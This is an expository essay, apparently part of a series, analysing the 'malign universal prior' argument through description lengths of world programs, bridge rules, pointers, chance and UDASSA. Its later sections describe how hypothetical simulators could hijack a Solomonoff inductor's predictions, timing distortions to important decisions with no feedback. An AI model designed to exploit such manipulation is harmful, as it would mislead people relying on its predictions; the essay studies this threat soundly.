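Prediction fails for the same reason. Suppose an inductor has received n bits and uses this universe to guess the next one. The string contains the recording followed by a 0 and the recording followed by a 1. They are adjacent entries in the list, and their indexes are equally long. If pointers are just indexes, the inductor has no reason to prefer either bit.

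The pointer can be made shorter if the recording has structure. For the camera's footage, it might contain a program that simulates the true physics, finds the camera, reads out its bits and looks up the result in the list. This would be the same as the hypothesis that locates the footage in the true physics, except for an unnecessary lookup at the end.

In any universe, a world program and a bridge rule that together produce the data can't be shorter than the shortest program for the data. So, apart from a small constant,

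K(bridge rule | world) ≥ K(data) − K(world).

In the All-a-Carte universe, K(world) is close to zero, so the bridge rule has to specify all of the observer's data. The honest hypothesis has longer physics, but the extra length is justified because it accounts for structure that the bridge rule would otherwise have to spell out.

### Infinitely many places

The universe may also be infinite. Cortês and colleagues report that its measured geometry is very close to flat, and that a flat universe is usually assumed to extend forever. Observations can't settle whether ours does.

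Every place in an infinite universe still has a finite pointer, just as every whole number has finitely many digits. But the pointers can't all be equally long. The Kraft inequality allows at most 2^1000 pointers of 1,000 bits, for example, which is too few for infinitely many cubic meters. Only finitely many places can have pointers up to any given length, so the weight of a pointer must fall toward zero for ever more distant places. The average over all places no longer exists, because there is no way to choose uniformly from infinitely many of them.

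The weights also have to fall fast enough. Suppose that a program numbers the places outward from some starting point. If place n could have a pointer of exactly log2 n bits, its weight would be 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The pointer has to be a little longer, because the machine doesn't know in advance how many digits to read. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a standard code that first gives the number of digits and then the digits themselves. It takes about

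log2 n + 2 log2(log2 n) + 1

bits. For place number 10^100 this is about 350 bits, compared with 332 if the program already knows that there are only 10^100 places.

The number of places within a given distance grows with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance adds slightly more than three bits to the length needed to specify a place. That length depends on where the numbering starts. A uniform universe has no marked center, but a program has to begin its calculation somewhere, and places near that point get more weight than distant ones.

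Continuous space adds no further difficulty. Hutter considers an infinite, continuous space-time whose particles are small balls. He numbers all the points whose coordinates are fractions and records whether a particle occupies each one. This again gives a single string of bits, in which every such point has a finite index. The camera's exact position may have infinitely many decimal places, but a program needs only enough of them to specify a point inside the right component.

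An infinite universe might also contain copies of the camera. *The cosmological model of eternal inflation* describes an argument by the physicists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin that a region the size of our observable universe can be in only a finite number of states. With infinitely many such regions, anything the laws of physics permit would occur infinitely often. The honest hypothesis could then use any camera whose recording matches the data. If one place in M has a matching recording, a program that numbers places outward should reach the first match at around place M, so the pointer takes roughly log2 M bits plus the overhead of the code. Making the universe any larger than that doesn't lengthen the pointer. Its length then depends on how rare the camera's recording is, and so on how much chance went into producing it.

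## How disorder and chance add to the cost

Entropy, a measure of disorder, rose as galaxies, stars and planets formed out of the nearly uniform early universe. Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. A gram of water at room temperature has an entropy of about 3.9 joules per kelvin, or 4 × 10^23 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out the actual arrangement of its molecules from all the others that would look the same.

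These numbers are vastly larger than the few hundred bits that specify a coordinate, but a program that simulates a high-entropy universe is not enormously long if the universe is deterministic and has simple laws and a simple initial state.

### Disorder from a short program

If a machine starts with a million numbered cards in order and shuffles them a billion times by one fixed rule, the result may look completely disordered. If we know only that the cards were shuffled, specifying their order takes about 18.5 million bits. But a program can produce the same order by starting with the sorted cards and applying the rule a billion times. It needs only the rule, the number one billion and a few lines of code.

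The same reasoning applies to a deterministic world. Up to a small constant,

K(state at time t) ≤ K(laws) + K(start) + K(t).

The last term is small. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, count time in Planck units and find that any duration up to the present has a description of less than 219 bits. They also prove that if a deterministic law never turns two different states into the same one, and the starting state contains no information about the law, then the description length of the state can't fall and can rise by no more than the length of the law (which here includes the duration). Any law a person could write down is too short to account for the entropy of a gram of water.

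To measure entropy, Ebtekar and Hutter round off each particle's position and momentum and take the description length of the rounded state. Changes in the rounded state look random because they depend on the digits lost in rounding. If those digits had no pattern at the start, K(start) was already huge, but if they followed a short rule, today's state still has a short description. Boltzmann's entropy is only an upper limit on the description length, which may be far lower.

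### When a part is harder to describe than the whole

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the true value for our universe may be close to zero. His paper *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996) begins with the fact that a part can have a longer description than the whole. A typical long recording in the All-a-Carte universe also has a longer description than the universe that contains it.

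His argument starts from the universe's wavefunction, the mathematical description of its quantum state. He assumes that soon after the Big Bang the wavefunction was simple and had the same properties everywhere. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly even density, just as it rules out a pencil balancing on its tip forever. The early state was therefore a superposition, a combination of many slightly uneven states.

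Gravity then turned tiny differences into large ones, so the wavefunction now combines a state in which Earth formed here with one in which it formed a meter further north, and many others. Gravity works the same way everywhere and in every direction, so the wavefunction as a whole is as symmetric as it was at the start. A program can still describe it by giving the initial wavefunction and the Schrödinger equation, which governs how it changes.

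Large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, and this process, called decoherence, prevents an observer in one branch of the wavefunction from seeing the others. Tegmark notes that the faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang is enough to keep a bowling ball localized to within a small fraction of an atom's radius. Each observer therefore sees stars in definite positions that follow no apparent rule, and describing that one branch takes an enormous amount of information.

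In his smaller example, a physicist called Angélica measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down. The final wavefunction contains an Angélica for every possible list of results and is no harder to describe than it was before the measurements, but a typical list takes n bits to specify.

The argument depends on the Schrödinger equation always holding. Tegmark concedes that if a measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to a single outcome, each of Angélica's measurements adds one bit to the description of the universe. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* (2001) raises further objections, including one based on the evaporation of black holes. But a program that has to print Angélica's list needs the n bits whether or not the wavefunction collapses. They describe what happened in the world if it does, and specify which branch to read if it doesn't.

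### Why the laws don't supply a location

In a deterministic world, the physical laws and initial conditions determine the camera's location, but a program still has to pick the camera out from everything else in the simulation.

Disorder makes this choice harder in two ways. First, it makes places differ from one another, so a program that reads from the wrong place almost certainly gets the wrong bits. In a world that repeated the same pattern forever, like a perfect crystal, every copy of the camera would make the same recording, and the program could read the first one it came to.

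Disorder also removes the regularities that could make an address short. If galaxies formed a lattice and each had a planet at its center, a short formula could locate a planet. In our universe, the address depends on the density variations that placed the Milky Way, the collisions between the bodies that formed Earth, and someone's choice of a shelf for the camera. Nobody knows a short calculation that derives that address from the laws of physics, and the counting bound makes one unlikely for a typical place.

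The shuffled cards are easier to find than the camera because they keep their numbers, so a program can look for card 7 wherever it has ended up. Particles have no numbers, and all electrons are identical. Tracing the camera's atoms back to the early universe doesn't help either, because they came from scattered places whose coordinates have no more pattern than the camera's own.

### One hundred coin flips

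So far we have assumed that the world is deterministic. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, describes noise as information that the laws and the initial state don't contain. A program that prints data that depend on noise therefore needs another source for that information.

Suppose the camera films 100 flips of a fair coin, the outcomes are genuinely random, and the rest of the honest hypothesis takes L bits. There are three ways to handle the flips.

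The program can contain a table of the outcomes. The table takes one bit per flip, so the program is L + 100 bits long.

Alternatively, the program can simulate every possible outcome. Schmidhuber points out that running all the histories of a random world takes less information than running a particular one. But the program must print the camera's data from one particular branch. After 100 flips there are 2^100 branches, so specifying one takes 100 bits.

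The program can also be probabilistic, in which case it has only L bits and gives each outcome of a flip a probability of 1/2. Each flip halves the program's weight, so after 100 flips the weight is 2^-100 times what it was.

| How the hypothesis handles the flips | Program length | Probability it gives the outcomes | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of outcomes | L + 100 | 1 | 2^-(L + 100) |
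| All branches, with one named | L + 100 | 1 | 2^-(L + 100) |
| Probabilistic program | L | 2^-100 | 2^-(L + 100) |

(The table ignores the few bits of code that each method needs for itself.) Hutter covers all three cases by adding a term to his total for the world program Q and the observer program S:

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log2 P(data)|

P(data) is the probability that the two programs together assign to the observed data. The last term would be zero if they predicted everything with certainty, but here it is 100.

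The two agree because, before the first flip, the programs containing the 2^100 possible tables have a combined weight of 2^100 × 2^-(L + 100) = 2^-L, the same as the single probabilistic program. Each flip then eliminates half of the remaining programs. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth similarly treats a mixture of deterministic hypotheses about simulations as one hypothesis that involves chance.

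More predictable outcomes take fewer bits to specify. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a probabilistic program needs about 47 bits to specify a run with 90 heads and 10 tails. A table can be equally short if it uses a code with few bits for likely outcomes and more for unlikely ones, which is how Schmidhuber proposes to compress the history of our universe. A program that runs every branch needs the same kind of code to name them. In quantum mechanics, that code would have to include the Born rule, which gives the probability of each outcome, because labels of equal length for every branch would still take 100 bits.

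Some outcomes that look random might not be. The string 11001001000011111101 could pass for coin flips, but it is the beginning of π in binary, and Hutter uses a longer version of it as an example. If a 60-bit formula generated our coin's outcomes, a program containing it would start with a 60-bit disadvantage to the probabilistic one, match it after 60 flips and have a 40-bit advantage after 100. Schmidhuber thinks such a formula could generate quantum noise, but nobody has found one, and most physicists treat quantum outcomes as random.

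### Costs that cancel

Real footage contains far more randomness than 100 coin flips. If a pixel receives 10,000 photons on average, the count will vary by about 100 from one exposure to the next. If the camera records the exact count, this variation amounts to nearly nine bits per pixel, or about 8.7 million bits for one frame of a million pixels. By comparison, specifying a place and a start time in the observable universe took 366 bits.

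The noise in the footage gives a rival no advantage. Hutter remarks that we can compare theories without counting the bits that none of them predicts, because those bits add the same constant to every total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest hypothesis needs 5,300 bits for its physics and bridge rule, that a rival needs 5,200 for everything it contains, and that the noise adds 8.7 million bits to each total. The rival's total is still 100 bits smaller, so the odds are 2^100 to one in its favor.

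The cancellation is exact only if both hypotheses give the same probabilities. A rival hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 49% when the coin is fair loses an average of 0.0003 bits more per flip. Over a million flips, that adds up to about 290 bits, which is enough to reverse the result in the example.

Random events in the history of the universe add nothing to the cost if they leave no trace in the data. Suppose the data is a camera's recording, and someone in another city flips a coin 100 times without affecting it. A program that includes a table of those flips is 100 bits longer than it needs to be. But there are 2^100 such programs, one for each possible table, and all of them print the right data, so their combined weight is the same as if the flips had never happened.

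Chance can also affect the pointer. Suppose a random event puts the only camera in one of 1,024 rooms, where it films a blank wall. The program can specify the outcome of that event in its code, which takes ten bits, and use the same ten bits as the room number. Or it can always read from the first room, where the camera has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being. The total is ten bits either way, and adding ten for the random event to ten for the pointer would count the same ten bits twice.

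A rival that produces the same footage of the blank wall without searching the rooms can omit those ten bits, because nothing in the footage requires them.

Now suppose every room has its number painted on the wall, in view of the camera. The honest hypothesis still needs ten bits to find the room, but the simulation then supplies the painted number. A rival hypothesis that doesn't search the rooms must specify the number another way, which takes about ten bits for a typical room. It can use fewer bits only if it gives this room's number a shorter description than most of the others.

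Any program that prints the data has at least K(data) bits. A single rival can therefore beat the honest hypothesis by at most the honest hypothesis's total bits, including its losses to chance, minus K(data). Randomness in the data raises this total and K(data) equally. Bits that serve only to locate the camera raise the total but not K(data), so a rival can avoid them.

### Without Wei Dai's assumption

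Wei Dai's comparison assumes deterministic worlds that never branch. In it, the simulators in Adversaria run a trillion simulations of Predictoria, the predictor's world. He estimates that each simulation has about as much weight as the real Predictoria. Their weights add up because they all reproduce the same history up to the moment of interference.

If Predictoria contains genuine chance and each simulation flips its own coins, the simulations no longer share one history. Each flip eliminates about half of the simulations that still match the data. A trillion is roughly 2^40, so after 40 flips only about one simulation is likely to be left. The honest hypothesis has also lost 40 bits by then, so on average the odds haven't changed, but a few more flips will probably eliminate the last simulation. If Adversaria is deterministic and can run only a limited number of simulations, its inhabitants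 eventually run out of simulations that match the data.

They might avoid this by writing probabilities to their output channel instead of definite bits. With a little extra code, a program could use these as its predictions and lose one bit per flip, just as the honest hypothesis does. An Adversaria with its own chance events could achieve the same result by using those events to determine the simulated coin flips, because its branches would then cover all the outcomes.

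Chance also makes the simulators' work easier in one respect. In a deterministic Predictoria, the laws and the initial state fix the exact number of photons at every pixel. The honest hypothesis needs no further bits to predict those numbers once the camera's location is specified, but the simulators have to calculate them exactly or fall millions of bits behind. If the numbers are random, the simulators need only the right probabilities, which a less detailed simulation may be able to supply.

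Finally, Adversaria's own history may depend on chance. If the probability that life arises there and decides to run the simulations is one in a million, the simulator hypothesis loses about 20 bits. Wei Dai allows for such a penalty, since some civilizations may be unable or unwilling to run simulations, but he expects the number of simulations to more than make up for it.

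## Pointing by description instead of by coordinates

The camera's place and start time take 366 bits to write out as coordinates in the observable universe. A program can leave the coordinates out if it contains a description of the camera and searches the simulated world for something that fits. Running time doesn't count against a program under the universal prior, so the program can examine every region of the world at every moment.

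The program runs the simulation forward and applies a test to each region. Whenever an object passes the test for the first time, the program adds one to a count. When the count reaches a number stored in the program, it starts following that object and printing its bits. The length of this pointer is roughly

K(description | physics) + log2 M,

where M is the number of objects in the whole history of the world that pass the test. (If that history is finite, the program can run through it once just to find M, which tells it how many digits to read. Otherwise the number needs a few extra bits to mark its own end.)

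A condition of c bits shortens the pointer only if it cuts the number of matches by a factor of more than 2^c. A ten-bit condition, for example, has to exclude more than 1,023 of every 1,024 matches. A narrower description isn't always longer, though. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who disputes Christiano's argument, points out that a test for prime numbers is probably shorter than a test for numbers with fewer than six factors, even though every prime has fewer than six factors.

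The description could also quote the recording itself. If a world contains 10^24 cameras whose recordings begin with unrelated random bits, the first 80 bits of one recording will match only one or two recordings. But this quotation is as long as the 80-bit index it replaces. A rival program that prints the same recording also has to include those 80 bits, just as it had to include the numbers painted on the walls.

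### Two descriptions of a camera

Nobody knows how many sensors the universe contains, so these counts are assumptions. Suppose that one star in 10^11 has a planet whose inhabitants build sensors. With 10^23 stars, the observable universe has 10^12 such planets. Suppose also that each planet produces 10^12 sensors over its history, 1,000 of which feed an inductor that guides important decisions.

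| Description | Assumed matches | Bits to pick one | Longest description that still equals coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor on an inhabited planet | 10^24 | 80 | 286 bits |
| A sensor feeding an inductor that guides important decisions | 10^15 | 50 | 316 bits |
| The same, if each planet has only one | 10^12 | 40 | 326 bits |
| The same, if the universe has only one | 1 | 0 | 366 bits |

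Large errors in the counts matter little, since a thousand times as many sensors would add only ten bits. The length of the description matters far more. At 286 bits, the definition of "a sensor on an inhabited planet" would have to fit into about 36 typed characters and start from fields or particles, which looks very hard. Hutter guessed that even the shortest program for the laws of physics would take 16,000 bits.

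But the honest hypothesis may need much of that definition anyway. A program that starts from coordinates still has to track which matter belongs to the camera as it moves and decode the camera's physical states into bits. If the same code can also recognize a camera that the program hasn't found yet, the search adds little more than a loop and the 80-bit index. Following an object is easier than recognizing one, though, so the search will probably need some code that a program starting from coordinates doesn't.

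Each condition in the description has to justify its own length. Hutter's list of all planets gave Earth an index of 78 bits. If only 10^12 planets are inhabited, a list of those alone needs 40 bits, so the word "inhabited" is worth including if the program can define it in fewer than 38. (If sensors exist only on inhabited planets, the program can drop the word, unless it makes "sensor" easier to define.)

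With these counts, the condition about important decisions removes 30 bits from the index. To shorten the program overall, the condition would need a definition that fits into about four typed characters, not counting code it shares with the rest of the program. Even if only one sensor in the universe met the condition, the saving would be 80 bits, the whole length of the index.

Pointing by description still takes more bits in a larger world. In Totani's universe of 10^100 stars, the same density of sensors gives 10^101 matches, so the index takes 336 bits. Both the index and the coordinates are 256 bits longer than in the smaller universe. In either universe, the index is 286 bits shorter than the coordinates it replaces, but the description uses up some or all of that difference.

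### The Presumptuous Philosopher

An online discussion of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the question of whether a pointer gets longer because there are more observers, or only because it is harder to say "my camera is here". In the thought experiment, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally simple theories, T1 and T2. T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1. A presumptuous philosopher tells the physicists that they don't need to run the experiment, because the extra observers already make T2 a trillion times as likely.

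The person who started the discussion imagined an engineer replying on behalf of Solomonoff induction. The engineer's hypotheses look like "T2 is true and I am person number 10^10". Larger numbers take more digits to write, so the engineer gives person n a weight of about 1/n. If T1 has one observer and T2 has a trillion, the weights for T2 add up to about 28 times the weight for T1. If both populations are ten times as large, the ratio drops to about ten, which seems odd because the proportions haven't changed.

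Other participants found that the weight of 1/n was a mistake because it leaves out the bits that mark where a number ends. One of them gave a simpler calculation with indexes of equal length. The single observer in T1 needs no index. Each observer in T2 needs an index of about 40 bits, which divides its weight by a trillion. Since T2 has a trillion observers, the total weights are equal and the philosopher's argument fails.

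This cancellation requires every observer in T2 to have the same data. If only one of the trillion has the right data, the inductor eliminates all the others, and T2 becomes a trillion times less likely than T1. With a search pointer, if k of the M matches carry the right data, the index effectively takes log2(M/k) bits.

One participant objected that there is no list of observers for a program to search. The program only has to specify where the camera is, and the number of bits this takes shouldn't depend on how many other observers exist. The author replied by asking for the minimum number of bits needed to specify the camera's location if it might be in any of N places.

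The counting bound sets a minimum average of log2 N bits for picking out one of N places, and coordinates take far more. If the number of sensors in the observable universe rose a thousandfold, an index would grow from 80 bits to 90, while the coordinates of a given sensor would still take 366 bits. The objection is therefore right about coordinates in a fixed volume, but the reply is also right that no method can average fewer than log2 N bits across all N places.

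As another participant noted, the difference disappears if a world has more observers because it has more space. Eight times the volume then adds three bits each to the coordinates and the index.

### Observer-moments and copies

UDASSA applies this arithmetic to conscious experience. The name stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", where the universal distribution is the universal prior. The idea came from a mailing list about theories in which everything possible exists. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, proposed encoding each "observer-instant" as a finite bit string and weighting it in proportion to its probability under the universal prior. The cryptographer Hal Finney presented the view as his favorite theory of this kind in *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005).

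Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines an observer-moment as a stretch of someone's consciousness too short to contain any perceptible change. The more weight an observer-moment has, the more likely you are to be experiencing it. Finney suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. The honest hypothesis has the same structure, except that it selects the camera's data instead of a moment of experience.

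It is also the structure of Hutter's complete theories, but Hutter picks the single shortest pair of programs, whereas UDASSA adds up the weights of all programs with the right output. Copies therefore count. If k programs of L bits each read the same data from different copies, their combined weight is

k × 2^-L = 2^-(L − log2 k).

Eight copies that are equally easy to find thus save three bits.

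The formula assumes that having more copies doesn't make each one harder to find. The wiki page *UDASSA* uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to show how this assumption affects probabilities. Beauty is put to sleep and a fair coin is flipped. She wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and a drug erases her memory of the first tails awakening. If all three awakenings have equally long programs, heads has a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. If the programs instead use one bit for the coin and, after tails, another bit for the awakening, each tails awakening has half the weight of the heads awakening, and heads has a probability of 1/2. The page leaves open which of these the universal prior would favor.

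The effect of a duplicate camera depends on the kind of pointer. If an identical camera with an identical recording exists on another planet, either camera's coordinates will do, so the pair saves one bit. With a pointer that searches by description, the pair also saves one bit if the two cameras are among 10^24 matches. If they are the only two matches, the index needs one more bit, which cancels the saving.

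Wei Dai later abandoned UDASSA for updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that looks best before any observations arrive. He said so in a comment on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, a post by Christiano, who had reached UDASSA independently by 2011. Dai gave his reasons in two earlier messages.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded your mind into a computer and will support your family if you correctly guess whether a ten-sided die shows 0. He rolls the die, and if it shows 0, he makes 90 copies of you before you answer. Across all ten outcomes, 91 of the 100 observer-moments are in the world where the die shows 0. Yet you should answer "no", because that supports your family in nine outcomes out of ten. Finney replied that you would still ignore the 91% when choosing even if the copies had diverged into 91 different people,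 so the problem isn't specific to identical copies. Dai answered that there is little point in computing the probability if we then ignore it.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, adds that nothing singles out one universal machine as the right one, and that the prior rules out anything a computer couldn't generate. He suggests treating the weights as measures of how much someone cares about each outcome. He didn't drop the view entirely, since in another comment he describes using UDASSA for what to expect to see "unconditionally" and updateless decision theory for decisions.

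The die game is an objection to basing decisions on observer-moments, and it doesn't affect the length of a pointer. An inductor built on the universal prior will weigh its programs this way whether or not the weights are a good guide to action. The choice of machine does affect pointer length, because a machine with a short instruction for "find a sensor" would shorten the pointer to the camera.

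### World and claw

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined UDASSA in two essays in 2021. He calls the part of the program that simulates the universe the "world", and the part that extracts someone's observations from it (a bridge rule) the "claw".

Carlsmith identifies two assumptions behind the view, which also underlie the split between physics and bridge rule. The first, which he finds fairly plausible, is that the shortest programs for our observations simulate a world and extract the observations from it. The second, which he doubts more, is that the code for the world is separate from the code for the "claw" that does the extracting. If the claw could reuse the physics code as a coordinate, one arbitrary place would become extraordinarily easy to locate.

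Even with both assumptions, some copies of a person will be easier to find than others. Carlsmith imagines a million identical people called Joe in numbered white rooms, and a claw that finds a Joe from his room number, written in binary. His machine reads three symbols (0, 1 and an end mark), so each extra symbol divides a program's weight by three. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four, so a Joe is 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

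If there are only rooms 1 and 2, the probabilities are 75% and 25%. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected value of $5. Carlsmith doesn't believe a Joe who accepts it should expect to come out ahead. Whenever both Joes take the bet, they lose a total of $40.

He grants that unequal weights have a use, since equal weights are impossible if there are infinitely many Joes. Unequal weights might also explain why we shouldn't expect to be brains that formed by chance in empty space. He compares this to a world that contains a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal and a library of every possible book of some greater length. *Hamlet* also occurs inside many of the library's books, but "the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter description than directions to the right shelf and page. A camera on Earth may not have a similarly short description.

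An observer's weight also depends on what kind of object the claw picks out. Christiano considers a computer two atoms thick that is simulating a person. If pointers pick out atoms, twice as many lead to this computer as to a computer one atom thick, so the simulated person has twice the weight. Splitting the computer into two thin ones leaves the total unchanged, which Christiano counts in UDASSA's favor. Carlsmith asks why the shortest claw should pick out atoms. If it picked from a list of computers, the thick one would count once, and splitting it would double the total.

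Likewise, if the component of a camera that holds the data fills 100 cubic millimeters instead of one, a hundred times as many starting points lie inside it, so a pointer based on coordinates can be nearly seven bits shorter. The larger size doesn't shorten a pointer that searches for sensors.

Carlsmith's objection about quarks bears most directly on how long a description must be. A claw written in the language of physics would be short, but one that grabbed data from an arbitrary point in space would almost never produce a person's observations. We might have expected to find ourselves reading the history of some low-numbered quark. A claw that aims at observers would do better, but the program would have to define "observer", which is a complicated and philosophically contested concept. "Sensor" is less contested, but it has no simple definition in terms of quarks either.

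He concludes that we are close to clueless about which claw is shortest. His example is a coin flip that puts ten people in rooms if it lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. The rooms have prime numbers on them, and the people wear hats of different sizes, some with pigeons on top. Standard rules for reasoning about one's own location give heads a probability of 1/10 or 1/2. To apply UDASSA, we would have to know whether primes, hats or pigeons give the shortest way to locate each person. We have the same problem with the camera. We can estimate log2 M by guessing the number of sensors, but we have no comparable way to estimate the length of the description.

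### Searching every possible world

The search pointers so far look for a camera in a world whose physics the program already contains. Cohen proposes a program that searches all possible worlds, which he calls a directly programmed anthropic update. Christiano uses "anthropic update" for the advantage simulators gain by imitating only the data streams that feed important decisions made with the universal prior, rather than every data stream in existence. Cohen argues that a program could make the same selection without any simulators.

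Such a program would generate possible worlds and weight each by the universal prior. It would search each world for inductors whose predictions guide important decisions, and collect the data streams those inductors receive. Then it would output these streams with probabilities proportional to their weights. Our camera's stream would be among them. Nobody in the program has any reason to tamper with the data, so the program's predictions would remain undistorted after a critical decision came up.

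The program saves bits by excluding streams that don't feed important decisions. If the streams that do feed them make up a fraction p of the universal prior's total weight, restricting the prior to them multiplies the weight of each by 1/p, which saves log2(1/p) bits. If p were 2^-200, an invented number, the restriction would save 200 bits, and there would be a net saving if the code for the restriction took fewer than 200. In the example with sensors, the condition about important decisions could save at most the 80-bit index. Here it can save more, because it also excludes worlds with no important inductors and so shortens the part of the description that picks out our physics.

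Christiano objects that this code would be long. The program has to contain the universal prior to restrict it, so it needs an interpreter, a program that can run any other program in the same language. He thinks that even simple interpreters are far more complicated than the simplest universes the language can express. The simulators can work out what the universal prior is by studying their own physics and the history of computing, which adds nothing to the length of the program that generates their universe.

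The word "important" raises a similar difficulty. The simulators can judge importance themselves, but the program needs a test that identifies an inductor under any laws of physics, finds the decisions that depend on it and measures how much is at stake. Christiano doubts that such a test is simpler than other ways of choosing data from a world, such as taking the sequence that occurs most often or reading from the highest-energy events.

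Cohen replies that the bits needed for an interpreter also count against the simulators. Advanced agents can arise only in a universe whose physics supports general computation, and he expects universes that give rise to simple computations to be at least as common as universes that give rise to life. He considers the restricted prior a simple computation. He admits he doesn't know how to write it, but presumes that a short version exists because the concept is simple. That is weak evidence about its length in bits, since "important" is a simple concept only to someone who already knows what people, predictions and decisions are.

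## What the simulator hypothesis pays instead

A program that simulates another universe needs code for reading its output from somewhere in that universe, though it doesn't have to find our camera. It prints the right data only if the inhabitants decide to copy our camera's stream and write it where the program reads. Christiano's argument works only if all this takes fewer bits than specifying our physics and the bridge rule.

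### The two totals

If "laws" again includes the starting state, the honest hypothesis has a length of about

K(laws) + K(bridge rule | laws).

For the simulator hypothesis, the total is about

K(other laws) + K(output channel | other laws) + C + S.

The output channel is the place and encoding from which the program reads. C and S are probabilities expressed in bits, like the coin flips in the camera's footage, rather than program text.

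C covers the chance that the inhabitants attempt the scheme and use the right channel. A chance of one in 1,000 adds about ten bits, which Christiano considers modest. Cohen agrees that ten bits are few compared with the full description of a world like ours, but warns against ignoring them, because the result depends on the difference between two totals and that difference may be small.

S depends on what share of the inhabitants' output goes to our camera's stream. They will probably want to influence many predictions in many universes, but a channel can carry only one stream. They might use random events in their own world to choose it. If our camera's stream has one chance in 2^100 of being chosen, S is 100 bits.

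The numbers in this table are invented.

| Bits for | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Our laws | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bridge rule to the camera | 400 | 400 |
| **Honest total** | **1,400** | **1,400** |
| The other universe's laws | 900 | 900 |
| Output channel | 200 | 380 |
| Inhabitants attempt it and use the right channel (C) | 30 | 80 |
| Share given to our camera's stream (S) | 100 | 100 |
| **Simulator total** | **1,230** | **1,460** |

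In case A, the simulator hypothesis is 170 bits shorter, so the odds in its favor are about 1.5 × 10^51 to one. In case B, the honest hypothesis is 60 bits shorter, so the odds in its favor are about 10^18 to one. The other universe has the same simple laws in both cases. The results differ because in case B the channel is almost as hard to describe as the camera, and the inhabitants are less likely to use it.

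The laws of the simulators' universe don't have to be simpler than ours. If they took 1,000 bits in case A, with everything else unchanged, the simulator hypothesis would still be 70 bits shorter. Wei Dai's comparison in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* gives both universes the same laws. His total for a simulation differs from his total for the real Predictoria only in having Adversaria's initial conditions and a pointer to the simulation.

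He takes the two totals to be about equal, so he expects a trillion simulations to far outweigh the real Predictoria. According to a reply to a commenter on the same page, however, a trillion simulations do not have a trillion times the weight of one. The counting bound supports this, because a trillion simulations need a trillion different pointers, which average at least 40 bits. Together, the simulations may therefore weigh no more than a single simulation at an easily described place.

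### Why more data don't decide between them

In both cases, the gap stays the same for as long as the two programs print the same bits.

One early reader objected that a manipulative program must print a million correct bits and then switch to manipulation, so it should be longer than a program that prints the same bits and carries on correctly. Christiano replied that simulating the universe includes simulating the Earth in 1997, but it doesn't follow that the shortest program for the universe is longer than the shortest program for the Earth in 1997. The switch to manipulation is part of the inhabitants' scheme, so it adds nothing to the program's length. The reader reread the argument and withdrew the objection.

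A review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that simulators can't have influence in the long run, because an inductor's total loss is guaranteed to be limited. Simulators lose weight whenever they distort a prediction and the inductor then sees the true outcome. The reviewer notes that nobody can calculate how much data this takes, and that the guarantee doesn't cover a world containing a Solomonoff inductor, since such a world isn't computable. Christiano replies that simulators can save their distortions for important decisions on which the inductor gets no feedback, or gets it only after a catastrophe.

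Wyeth thinks the simulator hypothesis does lose weight over time, though slowly. On his account, a full theory of a simulated Predictoria also has to specify when Adversaria interferes. Each pivotal moment that passes without interference eliminates the programs that specified it, while the honest hypothesis loses no weight.

How slowly the simulators' weight falls depends on the code for the pivotal moments. If programs number the moments with the standard code for whole numbers that Grünwald and Vitányi describe, the combined weight of all the moments after the nth falls roughly in proportion to 1/log n. The simulators would then lose half their remaining weight, or one bit, between the thousandth moment and the millionth. Wyeth expects that fear of Adversaria could affect Predictoria's decisions for many years.

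Wei Dai suggests that simulators could avoid even this loss by abandoning each simulation after interfering in it and starting a new one from an untouched copy. But the prior fixes the weight of every program, including those that read from simulations started very late, before any data arrive. Data can only eliminate programs, so restarting can slow the decline but can't reverse it.

### Whose channel is easier to describe

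In 2018 a critic objected that the simulators' output channel is as unnatural as the camera. Most simple ways to read a universe start at the beginning of time, long before anyone lives there. Xu adds that a universe's inhabitants may never be able to reach most of it.

Christiano replied that the same is true of the honest hypothesis. Our camera didn't exist at the beginning of time either, so the data rule out programs that start reading then, whichever universe they simulate. Only the relative simplicity of the remaining channels matters. The critic accepted this but pointed out that Christiano's argument requires the simulators' output to take fewer bits to locate than our data. Locating the data accounts for almost the whole length of the honest hypothesis, so the simulators would have no advantage if locating their output took as many bits.

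Christiano answered that simulators can search all the channels they could control and use the one that is easiest to describe, whereas the people who built the camera had no reason to make it easy to describe. Simulators can also concentrate on important decisions, and on people whose version of the universal prior favors the simulators' universe, without any code that defines "important". This satisfied the critic. In the totals, choosing the channel shortens the description of the output channel, and choosing the targets lowers S.

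In the Game of Life, for example, simulators could copy data from a hard drive to a single cell, which is much easier to read. They might be unable to control the cell at every step, because a machine that changes a cell takes time to act. Xu replies that they could compute the whole stream in advance and broadcast it quickly, and that if this proved impossible, they would switch to the simplest channel they could control.

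The simulators can also use many channels at once. Sending the same stream through a thousand equally simple channels saves about ten bits. Christiano mentions giant clumps of matter, unprecedented high-energy experiments and vast numbers of cameras. In his view, our camera has the advantage of existing earlier in its universe's history. Its world also has less going on, so there are fewer wrong structures that a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read it" could pick out. He expects both effects to be small.

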